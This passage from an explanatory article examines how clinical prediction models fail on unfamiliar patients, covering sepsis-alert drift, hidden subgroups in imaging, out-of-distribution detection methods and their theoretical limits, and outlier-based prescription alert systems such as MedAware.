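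That explanation is plausible, but the alert counts can't confirm it because Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. Many of the new patients were also dangerously ill. In the first wave, more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients died or had to move to intensive care. An alert could correctly flag one of these patients as in danger and still trigger a routine designed for bacterial infection. Sepsis models also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. One model examined in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* raised about six false alarms for every correct alert and missed 38% of sepsis cases.

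The pandemic did not disrupt every model. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and sudden kidney injury on records from two German hospitals. They found no surge in alerts and no significant fall in AUC during the pandemic. Each hospital had models trained on its own earlier patients, which may have helped. But the team compared whole years, so averaging could have hidden a surge that lasted a few weeks. Although the models still ranked patients about as well as before, their predicted risks for sepsis and delirium drifted away from the actual rates of these conditions.

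Slower changes can also cause errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Of every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 had sepsis. The model missed one more of those 11 than it would have in its training period, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A nurse would be unlikely to notice a change of that size, so hospitals need a way to monitor models after installing them.

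Michigan's nurses noticed the problem because the alerts kept coming. A model that wrongly reports low risk produces no alerts for them to notice. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how this could happen with sepsis. If a doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders few tests, some models may treat the missing results as a sign of low risk. The doctor sees the low score and delays testing further. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk. At hospital B in Korea, missing results probably had the opposite effect and led to more alerts. How a model treats missing results depends on what they were associated with in its training data.

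### Rare cases inside a common label

A case can be unfamiliar to a model even when the model was trained on its label. The label "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) covers both patients already treated with a chest drain and untreated patients, who are in far more danger. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained to detect pneumothorax in a public collection of chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

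About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the model could score well by recognising the drain. The overall score did not reveal this. A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing how many missed cases had no drain.

The same team found a milder version in a model for hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 that were subtle. If it had missed all 38, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

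Developers can look for weak spots by splitting the results into recorded categories such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this fails if nobody recorded the feature that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that the available categories don't always match the failures that matter to patients. Experts can add finer labels to the test data, but only for subgroups they think of, and new treatments can make those labels outdated.

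Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used software to group the images by similarity, then compared the groups' error rates. This worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few. The same method failed to separate the subgroups clearly on X-rays of arms and legs. Someone also has to look at each group and recognise what its images have in common.

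Prescription models probably have the same weakness, because "needs intervention" is a broad label. In the Korean study, the label covered wrong doses, wrong units, duplicate drugs and orders that pharmacists stopped for safety reasons. The main training set contained 812 such orders, so the model would have had only about eight examples of a mistake that made up 1% of them.

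## Can a learned system recognise that a case is new to it?

Splitting test results into groups can reveal weak spots only among cases already collected. A hospital can also check each case as it arrives by measuring how closely the patient resembles those in the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. If the resemblance is too weak, the software can withhold the model's answer or attach a warning, and a clinician decides without the model.

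This check is separate from the model's main task. A sepsis model calculates a risk of sepsis, and an OOD detector adds a second number for how unfamiliar the patient is. The rule for using that number is short:

flag the case if its unfamiliarity score ≥ threshold

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores. Four of them show the main ideas.

### Scores from the model's own output

The simplest score uses the model's confidence:

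unfamiliarity = 1 − highest softmax probability

The unfamiliarity score can miss a case that fits none of the classes, because the model may still give one class most of the probability instead of spreading it over several. The model in the earlier example gave pneumonia a probability of 99% both when its scores were 6, 1 and 0 and when they were −4, −9 and −10, so the unfamiliarity score was 0.01 both times.

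The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(class score) over all listed classes)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first set of scores gives an energy of −6.0 and the second gives +4.0, so the second patient looks much less familiar. The energy is useful only if unfamiliar patients get low scores in every class, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

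A developer can also train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and measure how far apart their predictions are:

disagreement = standard deviation of the models' predictions

Training pushes the models towards similar answers on familiar patients but not on unfamiliar ones. If five models estimate a patient's risk of death at 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. If their estimates are 10%, 20%, 35%, 60% and 80%, it is about 26 points, and the patient's case needs a closer look. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer.

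### Two normal results that don't fit together

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient's measurements are from those of earlier patients, taking into account which measurements normally rise and fall together. It does not use the model's answer.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is closely related to haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up. Suppose the women in a model's training data have an average haemoglobin of 14 g/dL, with a standard deviation of 1, and an average haematocrit of 42%, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the correlation between the two is 0.9.

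A new patient has a haemoglobin of 15.5 and a haematocrit of 37.5%. Each result is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, one above and one below, and a laboratory would report both as normal. For two measurements, the distance D comes from this formula:

D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the numbers of standard deviations from the average, and r is the correlation. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and r = 0.9:

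D² = (2.25 + 2.25 + 4.05) / 0.19 = 45, so D ≈ 6.7

If her haematocrit had also been 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the third term would have been −4.05 and D only about 1.5. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 31% of the training patients have a D at least that large, and fewer than one in a billion have a D of 6.7 or more. A high haemoglobin with a low haematocrit can mean that something interfered with the blood sample, but checking each result against its own normal range would not detect the mismatch.

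The general formula handles any number of measurements:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the patient's measurements, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is a table showing how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. For images, developers usually apply the formula to the numbers computed in a neural network's inner layers. They calculate the distance to the average of each listed class and keep the smallest distance.

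Averages and correlations only summarise the training data. If the training patients fall into two clusters, a patient halfway between them looks typical even though nobody like that was in the data. Comparing each new case with the original records would avoid this, but those records are often too private or too large for developers to send to a hospital. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the comparison for medical images without sending them. For each new scan, the hospital and the developer jointly train a small network to tell that scan apart from the training images, exchanging only the network's settings. If the network learns the difference in a few rounds, the scan is probably unfamiliar. Wagner and colleagues report better results than existing methods across 12 detection tasks, though training a network for every scan takes far more computing than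 calculating a distance.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a developer scores known cases that were not in the training data. With 1,000 such cases, putting the threshold at the 50th-highest score flags 5% of them. In the haemoglobin example, that threshold would be a distance of about 2.4. Flagging only 1% would raise it to about 3.0, and the detector would miss every unfamiliar patient whose distance falls between the two thresholds.

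The developer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance, at least while the patient population stays the same. At a rate of 5%, a hospital that runs its model on 400 ordinary patients a day gets about 20 false warnings. But without examples of unfamiliar cases, the developer can't choose or even estimate the share of them that the detector will catch.

To test whether a model recognises new cases, researchers leave some patients out of the training data and treat them as new. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) describes the usual procedure. Researchers mix the held-out group with ordinary test patients, rank everyone by the model's uncertainty and try many thresholds. They summarise the results as an AUC, the probability that the model is more uncertain about an unfamiliar patient than a familiar one. Other papers fix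 the threshold so that 95% of familiar patients pass, and report the share of unfamiliar patients who also pass. This share is called FPR95, and lower is better.

### Wrong images are easy to find

Software that checks photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, for disease may receive a chest X-ray by mistake and still report a probability of eye disease. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by employees of VUNO, which sells such software, compared two ways of screening out the wrong images, using 61,143 images from public collections. The simple method calculated 39 features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passed them to 100 decision trees. The other method used a deep neural network.

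Both methods had an AUC of 1.000 on the main data and on a separate test set of 15,234 images. At one image size, however, the simple method misclassified 1.5% of the separate set, or about 230 images. It ranked the images almost perfectly, so a better threshold than the team's fixed 0.5 would have avoided most of those errors.

At the smallest image size, the simple method took 31 milliseconds per image and the deep one took 183. Loading the image and the model took 173 of those 183 milliseconds. A hospital that kept the model in memory would avoid much of that delay, so the simple method's speed advantage may be small.

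The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that either method can detect new diseases. The team trained both on labelled examples of the images they were meant to reject, including brain scans, dental pictures and skin photographs, so the detectors learned to separate two known classes. The paper also lists the same skin and colonoscopy collections as sources for both the training data and the separate test set. A photograph of a retina with an unlisted disease is still round with dark corners, and this test gives no reason to expect the detectors to flag it.

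### Hospital records are harder

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether intensive care patients in two large American databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours. Most of the models predicted deaths well, with an AUC of about 0.84. They then tested whether softmax confidence, disagreement between models and similar measures of uncertainty would identify unfamiliar patients.

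One test multiplied a single measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a mistake with units might. Most of the models became more confident, and their uncertainty scores did worse than guessing at detecting the altered cases, even though such errors should be easy to detect, and easier as the factor grows. Simple arithmetic probably explains this. If a model adds 0.02 to its score for every unit of some blood test, a result of 100 adds 2, but the same result entered as 100,000 adds 2,000. A change that large pushes the model's probability to almost exactly 0% or 100%.

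Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of the training data, such as those with epilepsy or planned admissions. The scores picked out newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's, but failed on the other groups.

Methods that model the records directly, without using the prediction of death, did better on the corrupted measurements. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on newer versions of these tests, with 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. The table gives the AUC for two of them, an autoencoder and a flow model. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds it. Its score is the error in the rebuilt record, which should be larger for unfamiliar patients. A flow model transforms the training data to fit a bell curve and calculates how unlikely a new record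 is.

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Flow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| eICU, white | eICU, other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.611 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, younger | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.874 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart and vessel unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.794 | 0.318 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, younger | 0.568 | 0.516 |

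By 2023, the problem of detecting patients from another database was almost solved, but detectors still performed close to chance when the new patients were a different age group in the same database. The flow model was perfect on one task and well below chance on another, so a hospital can't choose a detector by its best result.

Among detectors that attach to an existing prediction model, the Mahalanobis distance did best on patients from the other database. Scores based only on the model's confidence sometimes did worse than chance on these patients too, but not when the model was a transformer, a newer type of network.

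Even the good results need careful interpretation, because Ulmer and colleagues found that the records in their two databases barely overlapped when plotted together. A detector trained on one hospital's patients might therefore flag nearly everyone at another, including ordinary patients for whom the model works well.

### Why red ink is easier to find than black

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that cases that look stranger are not always easier to detect. They trained models to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs that contained ink or a colour chart.

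The AUC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though black ink should stand out more against reddish skin lesions. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

The team tested 40 detectors and found the same pattern in most of them. They digitally recoloured the charts to check that the red and black marks did not simply come from different kinds of photograph. Charts in lesion colours were again easier to detect.

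An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that what a model is trained to look at affects which unfamiliar features a detector finds easily. The model was trained to recognise an enlarged heart, and the heart appears bright on an X-ray. When researchers added a small square to the images, the detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. After they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new models, the detector found dark squares more easily. The differences were modest, with an AUC 6.3% lower for dark squares in the original models and 4.3% lower for bright squares in the new ones.

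The Mahalanobis distance helps explain the effect because it divides by the variation in the training data. A large difference adds little to the distance along a direction in which the training cases already vary a lot. That is useful for haemoglobin, which varies between healthy people. In the skin model, however, the inner-layer numbers that varied most also tended to change with the colour of the ink, so a big change in colour added little to the distance. When the team removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap between similar and dissimilar colours shrank for several detectors. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and strong variation reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

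Detectors that use a model's inner layers lost an average of 7.1 points of AUC when the colour chart's colour differed from the lesion's, compared with 1.5 for those that use the model's output. But ten of the 13 output-based detectors had an AUC below 0.66 even on charts that resembled the lesions, so their scores had little room to fall.

Removing the colour directions would solve a hospital's problem with ink. But the next unfamiliar feature might be a reflection or an unusual skin condition, and nobody would know in advance which directions to remove for it.

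### Asking a physician about a few cases

Every score described so far relies on information fixed before the detector went into use. Some newer detectors adjust themselves as cases arrive, but their errors can build up without anyone to correct them. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds physician feedback on at most 5% of cases and uses it to adjust the scores of later ones.

CHILD works on top of an existing detector. Its scores run the opposite way from those above, so a high score means a familiar case. For each new image, it does the following:

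1. It adjusts the detector's score using the physician's earlier answers.
2. It looks at all the detector's scores so far and finds the boundary that best splits them into a low group and a high group.
3. It marks out a narrow band just above the boundary, where an unfamiliar case could pass as familiar. The width of the band is the distance between the lowest score so far and the score that 1% of cases fall below.
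4. If the new image falls in the band and the budget allows, it asks a physician for a diagnosis. The image counts as familiar if that diagnosis is among the model's classes.
5. It stores the image's inner-layer numbers in a collection of familiar or unfamiliar cases.

The adjustment in the first step is:

new score = old score + 0.08 × (similarity difference + bonus)

The similarity difference is the image's similarity to the closest stored familiar case minus its similarity to the closest unfamiliar one, where 1 is a perfect match. If either similarity is at least 0.8, the bonus is +1 when the familiar case is closer and −1 when the unfamiliar case is closer. Otherwise it is zero. An image with a similarity of 0.6 to the closest familiar case and 0.9 to the closest unfamiliar one has a difference of −0.3 and a bonus of −1, so its score falls by about 0.10 without any change to the model.

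Ye and colleagues added CHILD to a recent detector called OODD and tested it on two collections of skin images and two of tissue samples. The table shows FPR95, the share of unfamiliar cases that pass as familiar. The middle column gives results for a version that sends queries about randomly chosen images but uses the answers in the same way.

| Images | OODD alone | With random questions | With CHILD |
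|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 4 known classes | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin, 40 known classes | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| Bowel tissue | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Breast tissue | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Average | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Most of the average gain came from having a physician's answers at all. Choosing the cases carefully added about two points, though on bowel tissue, choosing them at random worked better. On breast tissue, CHILD hardly helped.

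Suppose a clinic has 1,000 images, ten of which show a disease that isn't on the model's list. At the average rates in the table, OODD alone would catch about three of the ten and CHILD about four, each with about 50 false alarms. A physician might also have to answer up to 50 questions.

The real gain could be smaller, because the tests used labels from the image collections instead of answers from physicians. Those labels were available immediately and treated as always correct. In practice, a diagnosis may have to wait for a biopsy, and physicians could see several similar patients before the result arrives. The test collections also contained many unfamiliar diseases. One had 40 known skin conditions and 158 unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar cases are very rare, the scores may not form two groups, and the boundary could fall among ordinary cases. Most of the physician's budget would then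 go to familiar cases.

CHILD can help with the second patient who has a new disease if the physician saw the first. Help for the first patient depends on the original detector, or on the case happening to fall in the band.

### Why no method comes with a general guarantee

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that there is a limit to how far a better score could solve these problems. Without assumptions about what the familiar and unfamiliar cases look like, no detector is guaranteed to approach the lowest error that its type of model can achieve, however much training data it has.

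One reason is overlap. Suppose that 20% of patients with pneumonia, a listed disease, and 30% of patients with a blood clot in the lung, an unlisted one, have the same results on everything the model measures. The detector has to treat them all alike. If w is the share of clot patients among all patients, the error from this group is:

if the detector flags them: 0.2 × (1 − w)

if the detector lets them pass: 0.3 × w

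When clots make up 1% of cases, flagging produces errors in 19.8% of all patients, while letting cases pass produces errors in only 0.3%. When clots make up half of cases, flagging is better, with errors in 10% of patients compared with 15%. Flagging becomes the better choice when the share of cases that are clots, w, exceeds 40%. But the training data contain no clot patients, so they give no information about w, and any fixed choice is wrong for some values of w.

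Even if better tests separated the two diseases completely, the guarantee could still fail. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that no method can guarantee detection from a lack of overlap alone. Suppose the training data include patients with potassium levels of 4.1 and 4.2 but nobody in between. A patient at 4.15 may be an ordinary patient the sample happened to miss, or may belong to a new group that occurs only there. Both possibilities fit the same training data, so the detector gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Collecting more data makes such gaps smaller but does not eliminate them.

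We have to rule out such arrangements to restore the guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri show what follows from different assumptions when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Does enough data guarantee detection? | Can we say in advance how much is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Unfamiliar cases lie at least a fixed distance away | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases stay within a known range |
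| The frequency of familiar or unfamiliar cases changes smoothly, without sudden jumps | Yes | Yes, if familiar cases stay within a known range |
| Familiar cases fill one region without holes or dents, and no single point holds a share of them | Yes | No |

The minimum distance is the easiest condition to understand. If no unfamiliar patient can lie within 0.2 of a familiar one, the patient at 4.15 must be familiar. With enough training data, nearly every familiar patient will have a close neighbour, and the detector can flag anyone who doesn't. Retinal photographs and chest X-rays are probably far enough apart to meet this condition, but patients aged 69 and 71 almost certainly aren't.

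These results concern the worst case, and a detector without a guarantee may still work well on the cases a hospital sees. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods succeed in tests because real data have helpful properties. But a hospital can't check the minimum distance for a disease that nobody has recorded. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that similar limits apply when success is measured by AUC, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

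### An unfamiliar patient and a wrong decision

Even a perfect OOD detector would only find unfamiliar cases, and an unfamiliar case is not necessarily an error. The child in an earlier example, whose kidney disorder called for a very large potassium supplement, is unlike almost every other patient, but the prescription was correct. A warning would be a false alarm if the detector were being used to find prescribing errors, though it could still be useful if a model had advised on the dose.

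Models can also work well on unfamiliar cases and badly on cases that the detector does not flag. In the skin study, Anthony and colleagues compared how much each colour of ink reduced the model's accuracy with how easily the Mahalanobis distance detected it. The correlation was only 0.39. Purple ink reduced accuracy by 20 points and black ink by nine, although both were among the colours that were generally harder to detect.

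The patient named in the misplaced heparin order may be a middle-aged man with ordinary blood results, like thousands of others in the training data. His Mahalanobis distance would be small, several models would make similar predictions for him, and the detector would correctly classify him as familiar. Only the order is unusual, and to detect that, software has to compare it with what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients.

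## Can an unusual order be flagged without naming the error?

Software can flag an unusual order without a description of the error. It estimates how often doctors take the same action for similar patients and raises an alert, called an outlier alert, if they almost never do. The pharmacist or doctor who receives it learns that the order is rare and has to work out whether it is also wrong.

### From a rare order to an alert

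Cyclosporine stops the immune system from attacking a transplanted kidney. Cycloserine is an antibiotic for tuberculosis. Their names are close together in an alphabetical pick list, and researchers have detected a series of mix-ups between them.

Suppose a hospital has the records of 20,000 patients who resemble a new transplant patient, and four of them received cycloserine. The probability of the order, given the patient, is:

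P(cycloserine | patient) = 4 / 20,000 = 0.02%

If the hospital flags any order below 0.1%, this order triggers an alert. Nobody had to write a rule about confusing names or label any earlier errors.

The 0.02% is not the probability that the order is correct. That depends on why the four earlier patients received the drug:

share of such orders that are wrong = wrong orders / (wrong orders + justified orders)

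If three of the four orders were pick-list slips and the fourth was for a patient with tuberculosis, 75% of the orders were wrong. Another drug might have been ordered for 18 of the 20,000 patients, three by mistake and 15 for good reason. That rate, 0.09%, is also below the threshold, but only 17% of those orders were wrong. The software can tell from the records how many patients were prescribed each drug, but not how many of those orders were mistakes.

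Suppose that 30% of the transplant patients receive too high a dose of cyclosporine because doctors on one large ward learned the wrong figure. An order for that dose has a probability of 30%, 300 times the threshold. To catch it, the hospital would have to flag every dose that fewer than about a third of patients receive, and most of those doses would be correct.

The heparin order in the wrong patient's record stands out only if similar patients rarely get heparin, so the same mistake can be visible in one record and not in another. Many hospital patients receive heparin to prevent clots, and if 40% of similar men get it, the order looks ordinary. If the man came in for a minor eye operation and one in 5,000 such patients gets heparin, the order looks unusual.

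### A model for every test and drug

Counting works only when a hospital has thousands of closely similar patients. With hundreds of test results and drugs to consider, hardly any two patients match. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, therefore trained a separate statistical model to estimate the probability of each action. Their score is:

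anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient)

The cycloserine order would score 0.9998. The "action" can also be something staff failed to do. If 95% of similar patients have a certain blood test, leaving it out has a probability of 5% and scores 0.95.

The team used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. They trained the models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on patients from 2005 and 2006. The system works as follows:

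1. It cuts each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day and summarises everything known by then in 9,282 numbers, such as the latest platelet count, its lowest value so far and the time since a drug was started.
2. For each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs, it picks up to 15 groups of these numbers that help to predict whether the patient will get that test or drug in the next 24 hours.
3. It fits a support vector machine, which finds the best dividing line between patients who got the test or drug and patients who didn't. The new patient's position relative to that line gives the probability.
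4. It calculates the anomaly score twice, once with the patient's data from before the action and once with the next morning's data. The smaller of the two is the alert score.

The last step removes alerts that have become pointless. Suppose doctors leave out a test that 90% of similar patients would get, so the first score is 0.9. By the next morning the patient has improved, and only 40% of patients in the new condition would get the test. The alert score is then 0.4, which may be too low to trigger an alert.

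Waiting until morning means that a patient who receives cycloserine by mistake at noon will already have taken some of it. The design also lacked much of what would be needed to catch the pick-list error. Hauskrecht and colleagues excluded drugs that fewer than 20 patients had received, so a drug given to four would have had no model. Such a rare drug is the easiest outlier to describe, but it gives a model the least data to learn from. The study's drug alerts concerned drugs that doctors had omitted or unexpectedly continued. The researchers also dropped any model that predicted doctors' behaviour too poorly (an AUC below 0.68), which removed 43% of the models for continued drugs.

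### What physicians made of the alerts

Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 of the alerts, three to each alert. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three said so. The table shows the results, with separate figures for strong alerts (those scoring 0.8 or more).

| Subject of the alert | Useful, all alerts | Useful, strong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 67 of 101 | 51 of 70 |
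| Drug unexpectedly continued | 32 of 66 | 10 of 19 |
| Missing drug | 22 of 55 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 121 of 222 | 66 of 99 |

About 55% of the alerts were useful, and the share rose from 25% for the weakest outliers to 66% for the strongest. Hauskrecht and colleagues take this as support for their central idea that more unusual actions are more likely to be mistakes. The link is real but modest. Alerts about missing tests did best in every comparison, and they made up 70 of the 99 strong alerts but only 31 of the 123 others. If strong alerts had been only as useful as the average for their type, about 60% would still have been useful. So the mix of types accounts for nearly half of the difference between strong alerts and all alerts.

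One useful alert concerned a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital's order covered one week, the patient stayed longer, and nobody renewed it. A rule could catch this, but someone would first have to anticipate that a patient's stay might outlast an order.

A false alert recommended restarting heparin for a patient two days after heart surgery, when most patients would be receiving it. The patient was bleeding and had gone back to the operating theatre, but the doctors had recorded that only in their written notes, which the system could not read. Anyone who followed the alert without checking could have made the bleeding worse.

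The physicians often disagreed about whether an alert was useful, with pairs of reviewers giving the same answer for 59% to 80% of alerts. The team had also chosen the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates, favouring high scores and patients with several alerts, so the 55% does not describe the whole set. The candidates came from 20,664 patient-days, or roughly one for every four days of care. A 30-bed unit would get about seven a day at that rate, though a hospital could set stricter thresholds. Because the reviewers looked at old records, the study could not show how doctors would react to the alerts during a shift.

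### MedAware's alerts

MedAware, an Israeli company, sells a system that applies the same principle to prescriptions, but much less is known about how it works. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021) observe in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* that the report of its main hospital trial gives no details of the machine learning, probably for commercial reasons.

Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, sent the company records from 2009 to 2013 for 747,985 outpatients. The software raised 15,693 alerts, or about one for every 48 patients. Reviewers then compared 300 of the alerts with the patients' charts. Three-quarters were valid, and Saria and colleagues report that 75% of the valid ones were clinically useful. The share of all alerts that were both is therefore:

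0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%

That is almost the same as in the Pittsburgh study. MedCity News later wrote that 75% of the company's alerts had proved clinically valuable, which leaves out the first of the two steps.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel then ran MedAware live on one medical ward for 16 months, alongside the hospital's existing software. According to counts cited by Nagata and colleagues, MedAware checked 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts, which is 0.4% of prescriptions, or about four alerts a week. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts valid and 80% useful. The published share of alerts that led to changed orders is 43%, but the cited count of 135 changed prescriptions would make it 48%.

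In 60% of cases the alert came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. A drug that lowers blood pressure may be right when ordered but dangerous two days later, if the patient's blood pressure has dropped. A check that runs only when the doctor enters the order misses such changes. The remaining alerts, only about 113 in 16 months, or seven a month, concerned orders that looked wrong from the start.

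*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) compares MedAware with Sheba's older rule-based system and reports that MedAware had nearly 100 times fewer alerts, five times the clinical relevance and over eight times as many prescribing changes. The paper doesn't specify whether the last figure is a total or a rate per alert. If it is a rate, each MedAware alert was about eight times as likely to change an order, but the old system produced so many more alerts that it still led to about 12 times as many changes overall. In that case, MedAware would be much less tiring to use but could not replace the rules.

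### What "68.2% new" means

*Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) provides the finding most relevant to novel errors. Its lead author, Ronen Rozenblum of Harvard Medical School, had also worked on the 2017 study. The researchers ran MedAware on outpatient records from two academic medical centres and found that the existing decision support would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts.

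Reviewers checked a random sample of 300 alerts against the charts and found 79.7% clinically valid. The study's summary doesn't give a separate figure for the new alerts, which made up 68.2% of all alerts, but the overall figures imply a minimum. If every invalid alert was new, then 68.2 − 20.3 = 47.9% of all alerts were both new and valid. So at least about 70% of the new alerts were valid, allowing for sampling error. This is good evidence that the method finds problems that a hospital's rules miss.

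The comparison is weaker evidence about errors that are novel in the strict sense. The existing system may have had a rule for the mistake that was too loose or switched off, in which case the error was not new to that system. The 68.2% also doesn't measure how many of the old system's valid warnings MedAware would have missed.

None of this evidence shows that the method finds kinds of error unknown to medicine. David Bates, a co-author, told ISRAEL21c that MedAware lets health systems catch errors "they didn't know they had", which is true of individual errors. But the most valuable alerts Rozenblum described to MedCity News involved patients who had received the wrong dose or the wrong drug, and pharmacists have always known about both kinds of error.

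The study also estimated that the system might have saved more than $60 per alert by preventing harm. Physician's Weekly quotes a caution that the alerts' value depends on whether and how clinicians respond. Nobody responded to these alerts, because the software produced them years after the prescriptions.

MedCity News reports that MedAware took no part in designing or funding the 2020 study, and that Rozenblum was director of business development for patient safety research at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Bates co-authored both Boston studies, and Eyal Zimlichman of Sheba co-authored the ward trial. Both men also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which repeats the earlier results without new trial data. Most of the favourable evidence comes from this small group of people. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but no hospital unconnected to the group has confirmed them yet.

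### Unusual doses

Nagata and colleagues tested a simpler, fully described method at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan. For each of 21 oral drugs, they plotted past prescriptions by the patient's age, weight and daily dose. A one-class support vector machine then drew a boundary that left at most about 1% of them outside. The method flags any new prescription outside the boundary as abnormal.

The boundary encloses combinations of age, weight and dose, while the Pittsburgh models estimate how likely an action is for a given patient. An unusually small patient can therefore fall outside the boundary even if the dose is right.

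The method flagged 27 of 31 real dosing errors that pharmacists had caught in 2019. One of the 27 was an order for 40 mg of furosemide, which makes the body shed fluid, for a baby weighing 460 grams. That was more than 14 times the maximum dose. The method missed another furosemide error, a prescription of 0.25 mg for a 13-year-old who needed at least 50 times as much. Babies take tiny amounts of the same drug, so the dose itself was probably not unusual enough to be flagged.

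All 31 doses were outside the limits in drug labels or a standard reference work, so rules containing those limits would have caught every one. The learned boundary has an advantage over such rules where no published limits exist, as for many drugs in children, but the study could not measure that advantage because its tests required published limits.

The team also altered ordinary prescriptions to create artificial errors. The method caught 96.4% of doses set at twice the maximum and 79.4% of doses set at a tenth of the minimum. For overdoses, 98.6% of alerts were correct, and Nagata and colleagues conclude that the system would avoid alert fatigue. But half of the prescriptions in that test were errors, whereas in the hospital's own records errors made up 0.01% to 0.44% of prescriptions, depending on the drug.

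The test results imply that the method flags about 1.4% of normal prescriptions, which fits the way the team set the boundary. In 10,000 prescriptions for the drug with the most errors, it would catch about 42 of 44 overdoses and raise 136 false alarms, so the PPV would be about 24%. For the drug with the fewest errors, there would be one error and 137 false alarms. (This assumes that all the errors are overdoses as extreme as the artificial ones.)

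### Rare care that is right

The most obvious objection to outlier alerts is that some patients need unusual treatment. The order for the child whose kidney disorder required a huge potassium supplement triggered a rule, and it would probably trigger an outlier alert too. An outlier alert may be harder to dismiss than a rule-based one, because it doesn't name a danger that the doctor can check and rule out.

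The problem is worst when the hospital has seen few similar patients. If it has seen only ten and none of them received a drug, the estimated probability of ordering that drug is zero. But if doctors in general give the drug to a quarter of such patients, there is still about a 6% chance that none of the ten would have received it. A zero based on 20,000 patients would be much stronger evidence that the order is unusual. Rare diseases therefore produce the least reliable alerts, and their treatment often looks strange to anyone outside the specialty.

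New drugs have no history at all. Nguyen, Syed-Abdul and colleagues (2013), in *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors*, offer one reply, based on a model they built from 103.5 million Taiwanese prescriptions. It measures how strongly a drug and a diagnosis go together:

Q = share of prescriptions with both / (share with the diagnosis × share with the drug)

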